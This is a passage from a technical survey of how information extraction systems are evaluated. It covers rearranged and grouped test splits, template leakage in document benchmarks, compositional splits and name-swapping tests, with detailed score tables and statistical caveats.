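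The actual score was 62.9%, so the new mix alone would explain about 25 points of the 27-point drop. CasRel did slightly better than before on partially seen triples, three points worse on unseen ones and eight points worse on entirely seen ones, which now make up only a seventh of the test.

This calculation is approximate because the weights count only labelled triples, while an exact weighted average of the group F1 scores would also count the triples the system output. Type F1 also leaves out sentences with mixed types. The error is small, though. The same method gives 63.6% for the rearranged test and 90.4% for the original, where CasRel scored 90.1%.

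The split between the two causes also depends on which change is calculated first, though the change of mix accounts for most of the fall either way. If CasRel's scores on each type of triple change first, while nine in ten triples are still entirely seen, its eight-point loss on that group counts heavily and F1 falls to 83.2%. The change of mix then accounts for about 20 of the 27 points.

On WebNLG, TPLinker and PRGC score about six points lower than expected. This may not mean much, because the expected scores are based on original type scores from only 42 partially seen and 17 unseen sentences.

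The drop from 90.1% to 62.9% therefore adds little to what CasRel's type scores had already suggested. The benefit of rearranging is a smaller margin of error. With 88 unseen sentences and a score near 50%, the margin was about 10 points either way. It is about 3 points with the 886 sentences in NYT-R and about 7 with the 174 in WebNLG-R. TPLinker's 1.7-point lead over PRGC on unseen NYT triples is still within the margin of error, but PRGC trails the other two models by at least 13 points on unseen WebNLG triples, and that weakness is probably real.

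### Deleting training sentences instead

The second method keeps every test sentence. Lee and colleagues picked a random 5%, 10% or 15% of the distinct triples in the test part and deleted every training sentence that contained one of them. In the nine-sentence example, if sentence 8 is in the test part and sentence 9 is in training, deleting sentence 9 makes the Tom Beck triple new.

The method leaves much less training data. At 15%, the NYT training set shrank from 56,196 sentences to 44,003, and the WebNLG training set from 5,019 to 3,193. Unseen triples rose to 7.5% of the NYT test set and 23.4% of the WebNLG test set. The table gives the results at 15%.

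| Dataset and system | F1 before deletion | F1 after | Entirely seen | Partially seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT: CasRel | 90.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 71.0% | 48.3% |
| NYT: TPLinker | 92.4% | 83.5% | 98.3% | 72.6% | 52.6% |
| NYT: PRGC | 89.1% | 81.2% | 96.6% | 70.3% | 50.9% |
| WebNLG: CasRel | 88.3% | 72.5% | 96.0% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| WebNLG: TPLinker | 89.0% | 71.1% | 96.7% | 65.3% | 60.8% |
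| WebNLG: PRGC | 88.0% | 66.0% | 93.3% | 60.9% | 58.1% |

Scores fell by 8 to 9 points on NYT and 16 to 22 on WebNLG, less than on the rearranged sets. But these falls are better evidence that the training triples themselves matter. The test sentences are the same before and after, so their difficulty cannot explain the change.

Having less training data could explain part of the fall, particularly on WebNLG, which lost over a third of its training sentences. To measure this, researchers would have to delete the same number of sentences at random and retrain, but Lee and colleagues report no such control. Their type scores suggest that the effect is modest, because all three systems still scored above 93% on triples that remained in training.

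The deletion experiments have another weakness. Lee and colleagues normally kept the version of each model that scored best on the validation set. After deletion, the validation set no longer had the same mix of triple types as the test set, so they kept the version that scored best on the test set instead. This raises the scores after deletion somewhat, so the true drops are probably a little larger than those in the table.

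### Later systems on the rearranged sets

Newer systems have improved on the 2022 scores, though not by much on NYT-R. Luo and colleagues published the largest comparison in October 2026, covering ten systems including their own. Five of the papers behind the other nine had not reported results on the rearranged sets, so Luo and colleagues ran those systems themselves. *RTF* (An, Hei and colleagues, 2024) had already reported overall scores for the RTF system, which was also in the comparison.

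The table compares these results with the scores reported on the original datasets under exact matching. Those scores come from the systems' own papers or, in a few cases, a later paper, and Gan and colleagues collected most of them.

| System | NYT | NYT-R | NYT-R, unseen | WebNLG | WebNLG-R | WebNLG-R, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CasRel | 89.0% | 62.9% | 42.3% | 86.4% | 68.6% | 41.5% |
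| TPLinker | 92.0% | 64.7% | 46.8% | 86.7% | 69.1% | 42.9% |
| PRGC | 92.7% | 62.6% | 45.1% | 88.5% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| SPN | 92.3% | 64.6% | 48.5% | 84.3% | 62.1% | 44.4% |
| BiRTE | 92.8% | 64.9% | 45.2% | 89.3% | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| OneRel | 92.9% | 63.9% | 44.2% | 91.0% | 70.9% | 39.2% |
| UniRel | 93.4% | 64.6% | 44.8% | 91.1% | 68.2% | 43.3% |
| RTF | 93.3% | 65.4% | – | 91.6% | 71.2% | – |
| SOIRP | – | 67.5% | 49.5% | – | 68.5% | 38.2% |
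| Luo and colleagues | – | 68.6% | 52.6% | – | 72.6% | 58.7% |

Some gains on the original benchmarks disappear on the rearranged ones. UniRel scored 1.4 points higher than TPLinker on NYT and 4.4 points higher on WebNLG, but 0.1 points lower on NYT-R and 0.9 lower on WebNLG-R. RTF kept part of its lead over TPLinker, which was 4.9 points on WebNLG and 2.1 on WebNLG-R.

Across the eight systems with both scores, the rank correlation between original and rearranged F1 is 0.35 for NYT and 0.50 for WebNLG (1 would be complete agreement). Using Lee and colleagues' reruns for the original scores of CasRel, TPLinker and PRGC raises the correlations to 0.61 and 0.71. With only eight systems, a correlation below about 0.74 could easily arise by chance, so a system's place on the original leaderboard is at best a weak predictor of its place on the rearranged one.

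Even on a rearranged dataset, a higher overall score can hide a lower score on new facts. On WebNLG-R, OneRel beat TPLinker by 1.8 points overall but trailed it by 3.7 points on unseen triples. It led by 2.3 points on entirely seen triples and by 4.5 on partially seen ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that OneRel easily overfits to seen triples, but the evidence is weak because a 3.7-point difference on 174 sentences is within the margin of error.

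An and colleagues had similarly concluded that OneRel "prefers memorization to generalization", because it trails TPLinker on NYT-R despite scoring higher on the original NYT. But a system that relied more on memory should do better on entirely seen triples, and OneRel scores slightly lower than TPLinker on those in NYT-R too, with 82.5% against 83.3%.

Luo and colleagues chose examples from WebNLG-R to show their own system doing better than OneRel, but the examples also illustrate OneRel's errors on unseen triples. In one, OneRel took "Ann Arbor Michigan" as the name of a city, when the labelled name was "Ann Arbor". In another, it labelled the chairman of the football club A.S. Roma as its manager. For a sentence about the population density of Albany, Georgia, it missed the density and returned Georgia as Albany's country.

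### How large the latest gains are

Luo and colleagues report gains over "previous approaches" on unseen triples of 3.1 points on NYT-R and 20.5 points on WebNLG-R. Both figures are gains over SOIRP, which had the best earlier unseen score on NYT-R but ranked third from last on WebNLG-R among the eight earlier systems with unseen scores. The best earlier system on WebNLG-R was SPN, with 44.4%, and the gain over SPN is 14.3 points.

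Even the smaller figure is outside the margin of error for a single comparison on 174 sentences, which is about 10 points. The 3.1-point gain on NYT-R is less certain. If the two scores came from separate samples of 886 sentences, a gap of that size could be due to chance. Both systems answered the same sentences, which makes the comparison more precise, but calculating how much more would require both systems' outputs for each sentence.

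The choice of settings is another reason for caution, because the system uses different ones on the two datasets. For example, one component uses attention, a method that lets each word draw on the others, on NYT-R, but a simpler network on WebNLG-R. Luo and colleagues report scores on the rearranged sets for different settings, and the best scores match their final results. If those scores also guided their choice of settings, part of the system's lead is adaptive overfitting.

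The size of that part is hard to judge, but the NYT-R results are sensitive to settings. The chosen version scored 68.6%, while eight alternatives scored between 64.3% and 65.4%, all below SOIRP's 67.5%. Removing the component that links the two names of a triple lowered the score only to 67.2%, but changing how that component works lowered it to 65.1% or less. These differences may be due to scores varying by a few points between training runs, and Luo and colleagues give only one score for each version.

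An et al. and Luo et al. ran OneRel independently and both got an F1 of 63.9% on NYT-R, but the first run had 67.3% precision and 60.8% recall, and the second had 70.8% and 58.2%. On WebNLG-R, the two runs scored 70.1% and 70.9%. Gaps of less than a point between systems, such as RTF's 0.3-point lead over OneRel in the table, therefore mean little.

### Rare facts may be harder for other reasons

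The rearranging method makes test triples new by choosing rare ones, so it tests novelty and rarity together. The deletion method helps to separate the two, because it picks test triples at random and some of those triples are common facts.

New triples were consistently easier after deletion. On NYT, all three systems scored about 6 points higher on unseen triples after 15% deletion than on NYT-R, and the same was true of partially seen triples. On WebNLG, the gap for unseen triples was between 15 and 30 points. The systems improved despite having fewer training sentences. Choosing models by their test score explains little of this, because that choice maximised overall F1, and unseen triples contributed little to overall F1 on NYT. Rarity, or something correlated with it, probably lowers the NYT-R and WebNLG-R scores beyond the effect of novelty alone.

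Rare facts tend to involve less familiar names. In WebNLG, a rare triple may also use a relation with few training examples, because the dataset has more than 200 relations and only about 5,000 training sentences.

On NYT, a rare triple may also have a wrong label. *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021) had people check the automatic labels in the test set of NYT10, a related version of the data. Of the 9,744 sentences automatically labelled with a relation, 32% expressed none of the relations on the list. Only 47.1% of the labels for pairs of names were right.

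Suppose that the text does not state 32% of the labelled new triples, and that a system cannot supply them from memory. A system that extracted all the stated triples and no others would then have a recall of 68%, a precision of 100% and an F1 of about 81%. A score of 52.6% on unseen triples in NYT-R should therefore be compared with a maximum of about 81%, not 100%. This maximum is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the error rate for the rare triples in NYT-R.

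Rearranging also makes the training part less varied. Of the 17,621 distinct triples in the whole dataset, 5,135 occur in the NYT-R test part but not in training, compared with 795 in the original. Gan and colleagues found that variety helps with new facts. They trained UniRel on NYT subsets of 11,925 sentences each. It scored 65.1% on new triples when the training triples hardly repeated, and between 58.9% and 59.9% when each occurred about three times on average. A system trained on NYT-R might therefore do slightly worse on new facts than the same system trained on a normal sample of the news.

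The rearranged test sentences also differ in structure. The share with only one triple rose from 65% to 79% in NYT and from 38% to 58% in WebNLG. This shift probably matters little. On the original NYT, CasRel scored 88.2% on sentences with one triple and 94.2% on sentences with four, so the shift alone would lower its score by about a point at most.

A low score on a rearranged set is a poor estimate of accuracy on any particular stream of new text, and could even be too high. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of splitting language datasets and found that even splits designed to be as hard as possible often underestimated the errors on new samples of the same kind of text. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), which studies dividing words into meaningful parts, found in one set of comparisons that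 deliberately difficult splits predicted scores on new samples better than random splits did, with an average error in F1 of 0.09 compared with 0.15. Yet the models trained on random splits did better on those new samples. For a system that will go into use, it may therefore be better to compare methods on a rearranged split and then train the chosen one on all the data.

### A rearranged set can become a leaderboard too

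NYT-R and WebNLG-R are public and fixed, so researchers can overfit them like any other test set. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists repeated use of the same test data as a source of overfitting and mentions keeping separate data for tuning as one safeguard.

Many researchers still use the original datasets, so the rearranged ones have had limited exposure to overfitting so far. *SMARTe* (2025), which presents another triple extraction system, used the original NYT and WebNLG splits. Gan and colleagues drew on Lee and colleagues' criticism but built a new dataset instead of using the rearranged ones.

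Testing on several hard splits would make overfitting to any one of them less rewarding, and would show whether a ranking depends on the split. Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets or, where new data is not available, several deliberately biased splits. The software library *Splytters* (2026) offers 31 ways of dividing a dataset. In its demonstration on a simple artificial dataset of points in two crescents, the same type of classifier scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five difficult ones. An extraction system's score on a single rearranged dataset could depend just as much on how the dataset's makers chose the test sentences.

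## Holding out whole document templates or combinations of known parts

Business documents repeat layouts as well as facts, and a model that has memorised where a supplier prints the total can find it without using the words around it. To test a model on new layouts, researchers can use a grouped split, which puts all documents with the same layout in either the training set or the test set.

### How a grouped split works

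A grouped split takes three steps:

1. Decide what the training and test parts must not share, such as a supplier or a template.
2. Sort the documents into clusters that share it.
3. Assign each whole cluster to training, validation or test.

Suppose a company has twelve invoices: five from Northgate, three from Hartmann, two from Vela, and one each from Osk and Brill. Hartmann's three invoices and Osk's one would make a four-invoice test set that shares no supplier with the training set. A random split would almost never separate the suppliers this way, because only 3 of the 495 ways to choose four invoices do so.

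The method suits documents better than sentences. An invoice has one supplier, but a sentence can contain several facts, each of which links it to other sentences. If researchers grouped news sentences by name, every sentence that mentions the United States would join one cluster, along with every sentence about anyone else named in them. Most of the dataset could end up in that cluster, leaving too little to divide between training and test sets.

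The choice of split can matter more than the choice of model. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) tested a model that identifies the type of script in images of manuscript pages, which is a different task from extraction. The model was right on 97% of pages from manuscripts it had seen other pages of, and on 54% of pages from new manuscripts. On image patches without any writing, it still gave the correct script 73% of the time when it had seen other pages of the manuscript, compared with 25% when it had not. It must have been recognising the manuscript by something other than the script, which helps to explain the gap between seen and new manuscripts.

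Similar drops occur in extraction. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, describe an earlier experiment on synthetic Spanish electricity bills. A classifier read the text in windows of eleven words and decided which field, if any, the middle word belonged to. Its precision fell from 91.9% on templates from the training data to 67.2% on new ones. The training set has 30,000 bills but only six templates, so a large dataset can still have little variety in layout.

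### Repeated templates in SROIE and FUNSD

SROIE and FUNSD are standard benchmarks for field extraction. SROIE has about 1,000 scanned receipts, from which a system must extract the business's name and address, the date and the total. FUNSD has 199 noisy scans of forms, in which a system must mark the headers, questions and answers. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023) found in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* that 75% of SROIE's test receipts and 16% of FUNSD's test forms share a template with a training document.

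For SROIE, they grouped receipts by business, which gave groups of between 1 and 76 receipts. Forms rarely name a single issuer so clearly, so for FUNSD they compared the printed questions. If Q(A) is the set of questions on form A, then:

Overlap(A, B) = |Q(A) ∩ Q(B)| / max(|Q(A)|, |Q(B)|)

For example, if form A has 20 questions, form B has 16 and they share 15, the overlap is 15/20 = 0.75. Laatiri and colleagues grouped some forms by hand, tested several thresholds against those groups, and chose 0.7. Forms A and B would therefore count as one template. Dividing by the larger number keeps a short form from matching every long form that contains its questions. A form with eight questions, all on form A, would have an overlap of 0.4 with form A. The largest group in FUNSD had four forms, and 8 of the 50 test forms matched a training form.

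They then split both datasets again so that no group appeared in both the training and test sets, and retrained 14 models. Some use only the text. The LayoutLM models and LiLT also use each word's position on the page, and the second and third versions of LayoutLM use the page image too. Each score is averaged over four splits of the remaining data into training and validation sets. The table shows F1 for five of the models.

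| Model | SROIE, official split | SROIE, grouped split | FUNSD, official split | FUNSD, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (text only) | 92.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| RoBERTa-large (text only) | 95.0% | 87.9% | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| LiLT-base | 95.4% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 84.8% |
| LayoutLMv2-large | 96.6% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| LayoutLMv3-large | 95.9% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% |

On SROIE, the average score of the 14 models fell from about 94% on the official split to about 86% on the grouped split. If three-quarters of the official test receipts come from known businesses, and the rest are as hard as those in the grouped split, the average score on known businesses must have been about (94.3 − 0.25 × 85.6) / 0.75 = 97%. Precision fell more than recall. For BERT-base, precision dropped from 92.4% to 77.0% and recall from 92.7% to 86.2%. The model still found most of the right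 values on new receipts, but it also marked many wrong ones.

LayoutLMv2-large ranked first on the official split and fourth on the grouped one, while LiLT moved from fourth to first. The same seven models filled the top seven places on both splits, but their order within the seven was only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.17). Someone choosing a model to read receipts from new businesses could have used the official leaderboard to rule out the weak models, but not to choose among the strong ones.

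LiLT's first place is uncertain. It leads LayoutLMv3-large by 0.9 points, but scores on a test set of about 350 receipts with four fields each would have a margin of error of nearly two points either way, even if the receipts were independent.

Laatiri and colleagues conclude that text-only models depend more on repeated templates than other models do. They report that scores on SROIE fall by an average of 10.5 points for text-only models and 7.5 for the others. Those averages match the results for the smaller version of each model. With the larger versions included, the falls are 9.6 and 8.0 points, so the difference shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.6.

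On FUNSD, the models that use layout averaged the same score on both splits, about 87%. A 16% overlap should have only a small effect. If forms with known templates were ten points easier, removing them would lower the overall score by only 1.6 points. Text-only models fell by nearly four points, but the official test set has 50 forms, so differences of a few points are weak evidence either way.

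The fall in score on SROIE also has two possible explanations. Receipts from one business share a layout and the business's name and address, which are two of the four values to extract. A model could have memorised those values as well as their positions. Grouping by business removes both advantages, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Synthetic documents give researchers more control over what they hold out. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) generated 3,748 images of cheques, taking the payees, amounts and dates for the test images from separate rows of a table and the backgrounds from a separate pool. Two rows can name the same payee, so separate rows do not guarantee different values. To measure memorisation of layouts and values separately, researchers would need four test groups, one for each combination of known or new layouts with known or new values.

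### What counts as the same template

How much templates repeat depends on how broadly researchers define a template. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *VRDU*, say that all SROIE receipts use the same template, while Laatiri and colleagues treat each business as having its own. Under the broader definition, a grouped split of SROIE would be impossible because there would be only one group.

Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction*, used a more detailed definition of layout for 6,680 invoices and similar documents, based on where each type of field appears. Their program first checked whether documents had the same fields at similar horizontal positions. It ignored vertical position because a longer table pushes everything below it down the page. It then compared text that rarely changes between documents from one sender,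 such as the sender's address and the table headings.

The program merged similar documents into clusters, and people corrected the result, leaving 1,152 clusters. They checked only likely merges and splits, because checking every pair of clusters would have taken more than half a million comparisons. When Šimsa and colleagues used the program without correction to assign 100 other documents to the existing clusters, it placed 72 of them, and 86% of those placements were right. A wrong placement can put two documents with the same layout on opposite sides of the dataset split.

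Grouping can also be fully automatic, but published accuracy figures can overstate how well it works. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) gave two of its clustering methods the true number of templates in advance, which someone with a new collection of documents would not know.

### Mixing known and new layouts in one test set

DocILE's test set deliberately contains both known and new layouts. Of its 1,000 documents, about a quarter have a layout with no examples available for training, a quarter have one with one to three examples, and half have one with four or more. The table shows the F1 of RoBERTa-base, a text-only model, on the benchmark's two tasks. The first is to locate single fields such as the invoice number, and the second is to locate the entries in a table of goods or services and group them by item.

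| Examples of the layout available for training | Single fields | Table entries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| One to three | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| Four or more | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| Whole test part | 66.4% | 68.6% |

The overall score depends on the mix of familiar and new layouts chosen by the benchmark's makers, but a company can use the separate scores to estimate the result for its own mix. If 90% of its invoices have familiar layouts with at least four training examples and the rest are new, the expected F1 on single fields is roughly 0.9 × 74.2 + 0.1 × 52.4 = 72%. If every invoice comes from a new supplier, it is 52%. A purely grouped test set would give only the score for new layouts, and a random one would combine the two in unknown proportions.

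The gaps do not measure the effect of exposure alone. On table entries, the model did three points worse on layouts with one to three examples than on layouts with none. A few examples are unlikely to have done harm, so the documents in that group were probably harder. *Extended Overview of DocILE 2023* (Šimsa, Uřičář and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern among the systems entered in a competition on the benchmark.

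In the competition, a high overall rank also did not always carry over to new layouts. The ranking for single fields used average precision, which takes account of a system's confidence in each output. GraphDoc, which uses text, layout and images, came first overall and in each of the three groups. YOLOv8, an object detector given the page image and a grid encoding its characters, came second overall but fourth on new layouts, behind a RoBERTa baseline that the organisers supplied. YOLOv8 was second again on layouts with one to three training examples. The organisers suggest that it overfitted because its team did not use the benchmark's 932,000 unlabelled documents, but they did not test this explanation.

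### What eleven test templates leave out

A grouped split needs many groups, and some document datasets have few. Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2027) made 7,000 images of filled-in forms for *FormStruct-Bench*, 100 from each of 70 templates. The task is to recover the form's structure, including its sections, tables, fields and checkboxes. They assigned 49 templates to training, 10 to validation and 11 to testing, so no layout occurs in more than one part.

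The test part covers a much narrower range of forms than the whole dataset. Government and immigration forms make up 27% of the training templates and business forms 16%, but neither appears in the test part. Finance, banking and utilities forms make up 12% of the training templates but 36% of the test templates. Training forms have one to eight regions, while test forms have four to six. Ban and colleagues therefore warn against using the test score to judge performance on the missing domains or on very simple and very complex forms.

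Some of this loss was avoidable. The dataset has 14 government and immigration templates, and moving one of them to the test part would not have caused leakage. Eleven templates are enough to cover all eight named domains, but too few to match the dataset's mix of domains, languages and complexity levels at once, because each template is 9% of the test part.

The small number of templates also makes the score less certain than 1,100 images would suggest. If a model misreads one image of a form, it is likely to misread others with the same layout. For n images in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of independent images is:

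n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n = 1,100, m = 100 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,100 / 10.9, or about 101. If all images of a template succeeded or failed together, it would be 11. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) therefore recommends calculating margins of error by resampling whole suppliers or templates instead of single pages.

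### New combinations of known parts

Holding out a whole template makes almost everything about the layout new. Researchers may instead want to know whether a model can handle new combinations of things it has already learned. Unseen triples do not isolate this ability, because some contain new names, and the rearranged triple datasets also over-represent rare facts.

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a way to separate new combinations from new parts. They designed it for semantic parsing, which turns a question into a formal database query, rather than for extraction. They call the parts "atoms" and the combinations "compounds". In a good split, atoms are about equally common in training and test, while the distributions of compounds differ as much as possible.

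To measure this, they compare two distributions P (training) and Q (test) with the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P, Q) = Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

Here p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in training and test. The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no items in common. The two divergences are:

- atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5, calculated on the atoms;
- compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1, calculated on the compounds.

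Setting α = 0.5 weights training and test equally, which suits the aim of making their atoms match. For compounds, α = 0.1 makes C depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training, and much less on how often. If α were 0 and the sum included only compounds that occur in training, C would be the share of test compounds that are already known.

In a small example, the atoms could be people and relations, with the third part of each triple ignored. The training set has equal numbers of triples about Ana Ruiz's birthplace and Tom Beck's employer.

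| | Ruiz, born in | Ruiz, works for | Beck, born in | Beck, works for | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | – |
| Test set 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Test set 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.46 |
| Test set 3 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |

In all three test sets, each person and each relation is as common as in training, so the atom divergence is 0. Half of the triples in test set 2 are new combinations, and its compound divergence is close to that share, at 1 − 2 × (0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9) = 0.46. A model that had learned "Ana Ruiz goes with born in" would do well on test set 1 and badly on test set 3, although neither contains a new name or relation.

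Real datasets rarely divide so neatly, so Keysers and colleagues use a program that starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, choosing the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes examples to undo poor early choices. They aim for the highest possible compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02.

They tested the method on 239,357 questions generated by rule from Freebase, such as whether a certain person directed a certain film. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are the ways the rules combine. They trained three kinds of neural network on about 96,000 questions.

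| Network | Accuracy on a random split | Accuracy with maximum compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits. Differences in length between training and test examples accounted for 11% to 22%, but length may still have contributed, because in the splits with maximum divergence the training questions were shorter on average than the test questions.

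These figures are averages over three splits on which scores differ considerably. The networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first, so the other two must have averaged below 15%, although all three have nearly the same divergence. The models are also outdated. Keysers and colleagues trained the networks from scratch, without the pre-training on large amounts of text that BERT and later models receive, and they named such pre-training as a promising remedy.

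As a precaution, they chose the networks' settings on a random split, because settings chosen on validation data with the same divergence as the test data would be tuned to that kind of difficulty. The same precaution applies to any deliberately difficult split.

### Applying the idea to triples

The method is harder to use on extraction datasets. Keysers and colleagues generated their questions, so they knew which rules each one combined, and they replaced the names with placeholders. In real text, many names occur only once or twice, so a program cannot make each name equally common in training and test. Relations are more practical atoms because there are fewer of them and most occur many times. The compounds would be sets of relations that occur in the same sentence, or pairings of a relation with an entity type.

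Xu, Titov and Lapata's *Compositional Generalization for Data-to-Text Generation* (2023) reports tests on new sets of relations in WebNLG, though in the dataset's original direction, where the model writes a text from triples. They trained models on examples with at most two, three or four triples and tested them on examples with up to seven. They also made a smaller version of the training data with only one example of each set of relations. It has 2,203 examples, while the full version has 18,101, so each set of relations occurs about eight times on average. A random split therefore mostly tests familiar combinations of relations as well as familiar facts.

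The language model T5 did not generalise well to the larger sets. Xu and colleagues got better results by first dividing the relations into smaller groups that had occurred together in training, then generating a sentence for each group. But their split does not isolate the effect of new combinations, because the test inputs are also longer. Keysers and colleagues found that splits by output length produced lower accuracy than their compound divergence would predict. An extraction test of this kind should compare new and known sets of relations of the same size.

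### From new names to new phrasings and new relations

In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) held out three different units in one set of experiments, which gives a rough order of difficulty. They turned each relation into questions. For "occupation", for example, the model received a sentence about Steve Jobs and the question "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?", and had to mark the answer or indicate that there was none. Paid online workers wrote the questions, and about ten remained for each of 120 relations after checking.

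| What was new in the test part | F1 |
|---|---|
| The entity in the question | 89.4% |
| The phrasing of the question | 83.1% (86.6% with known phrasings) |
| The relation | 39.6% |

Combining the answers to three differently worded questions raised the score on new relations to 41.1%.

New question phrasings lowered scores by only 3.5 points. This is the best-controlled result of the three, because the same models answered the same test examples with known and new questions. But only the questions were rephrased, so the experiment does not show how well the models would handle new ways of stating the relation in the text, which an ordinary extraction system would face.

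Two differences help to explain why the 89.4% on new entities is so much higher than the 42% to 53% that systems reach on unseen triples in the rearranged NYT. First, Levy and colleagues separated examples only by the entity in the question. Steve Jobs could appear only in the test part, but his answer, "businessman", could also be the answer for someone in training. Many of these triples would count as partially seen under the definitions used for NYT. Second, the task is easier than triple extraction because the question supplies the first entity and the relation.

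Scores fell much further on new relations, and the size of the fall depended on how the relation was presented to the model. A version that received an arbitrary code for each relation scored 90.3% on new entities but 4.3% on new relations. A conventional extraction system of the time scored 72.9% and 0%. Neither system had any information about what an unfamiliar code meant, whereas the main model could use the words of a question.

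A model can correctly answer a question about a new relation without understanding the relation. Levy and colleagues examined 60 answerable questions about new relations and found that the main clue was the type of answer in 58% and the wording of the relation in 42%. For instance, a question beginning with "When" can often be answered by marking the only date in the sentence. Among 40 examples without an answer, only 14 contained a wrong candidate of the right type. The model answered 2 of those 14 incorrectly, compared with 1 of the other 26. A harder test would include more sentences with a wrong candidate of the right type.

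### Choosing what to hold out

The right unit depends on what will be new when the system is in use.

| Intended use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| More invoices from the same suppliers | Individual invoices |
| Invoices from new suppliers | Suppliers and their templates |
| Sale of the system to other companies | Whole customer companies |
| Adding new facts to a knowledge graph | Facts |
| Adding a relation to the list | Relations |

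Lonkar recommends splitting by the highest practical unit that keeps related documents together, such as the customer, supplier, template or time period. He also proposes publishing three separate test parts: one with known templates, one with new templates or institutions, and one with later documents or different scanning conditions. He does not test this proposal experimentally, but DocILE's results support separating the first two parts, since a system's rank can differ between them.

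Grouping documents by supplier alone or by template alone is sometimes not enough. A supplier may change its invoice design, and two suppliers may use the same accounting software and so the same template. Holding out suppliers would then leave some templates in both the training and test sets. To prevent this, researchers can put two documents in the same cluster if they share either a supplier or a template, though this produces fewer, larger clusters.

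Large clusters make it hard to build a balanced test set. SROIE's largest group has 76 receipts, which would be 22% of a test set of 350, so a model could gain or lose many points on that one business. DocILE limits the test set to 20 documents from any layout with fewer than four training examples. A limit like this keeps one layout from dominating, but researchers have to leave out the surplus documents, because training on them would make the layout a known one.

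Datasets with very few templates leave even less choice. One of VRDU's two collections has 1,915 registration forms but only three templates. If at least one template is used for training, the test set can contain at most two, so a score on those forms is evidence about only one or two layouts, regardless of the number of documents.

When training takes little enough compute to repeat, researchers can get more from a small number of groups by rotating which ones they hold out. With FormStruct-Bench's 70 templates, they could train seven models, each with a different ten templates held out. This would test every template once, always with a model that had not trained on that layout. Averaging over 70 templates instead of 11 would make the margin of error about two and a half times smaller, and the test would cover every domain in the dataset. The drawback is that every test document is also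 a training document in other rounds, so a public leaderboard could not keep the answers secret.

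## Changing the names or facts in test sentences

When researchers compare seen items with unseen ones, or an old split with a new one, they usually compare different sentences, and some sentences are harder than others. They can avoid this by changing only the names in a test sentence. A system that relies on the words that state the relation should return the same relation for the new names. If it was right before the change and wrong after it, either the old names helped it or the new ones misled it.

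### Swapping killer and victim

Taillé and colleagues swapped the two names in sentences from CoNLL04. For example, they changed "John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated President Lincoln, was an actor" so that Lincoln assassinated Booth. The original triple, (John Wilkes Booth, Kill, President Lincoln), is in the training set. A system that relies on the wording of the swapped sentence should extract (President Lincoln, Kill, John Wilkes Booth), while one that relies on memory will extract the original triple.

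The names can only be swapped in relations that have a direction and link two names of the same type. In CoNLL04, only "Kill", which links people, and "Located in", which links places, meet both conditions. Taillé and colleagues used only sentences with exactly one triple of the relation. Their recall figures are consistent with 45 sentences for "Kill" and 37 for "Located in", so the test is small. The table shows F1, averaged over five training runs.

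| Relation and system | Original sentences | Swapped sentences: correct triple | Swapped sentences: false original triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill: SpERT | 86.2% | 35.0% | 57.8% |
| Kill: SpERT without the words between the names | 85.1% | 35.4% | 58.5% |
| Kill: TABTO | 89.6% | 27.6% | 59.5% |
| Kill: PURE | 84.1% | 52.3% | 14.3% |
| Located in: SpERT | 75.0% | 24.9% | 33.5% |
| Located in: SpERT without the words between the names | 78.3% | 30.3% | 24.8% |
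| Located in: TABTO | 85.3% | 36.1% | 34.9% |
| Located in: PURE | 81.2% | 59.3% | 5.1% |

On the "Kill" relation, every system except PURE extracted the false original triple more often than the correct one. Taillé and colleagues say that SpERT and TABTO also did so on "Located in", but TABTO's two scores there are almost equal.

PURE uses one model to find the names and their types, and a second to choose the relation for each pair, using markers that show the types. The other systems use a shared representation of each name for both steps, so their relation step works more directly from the name itself. Taillé and colleagues think this is why the change affected PURE less. The markers cannot show who killed whom, since both names belong to people, but they may make the second model less dependent on "Lincoln" and "Booth". This explanation is plausible but untested. Taillé and colleagues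 did not retrain PURE without the type markers, and its use of a separate language model for each step could also explain the result.

PURE's advantage comes partly from giving no answer more often. It found the correct triple in 44% of the swapped "Kill" sentences and the false one in 12%, so it extracted neither in at least 44%. On the original sentences, it missed only 19%.

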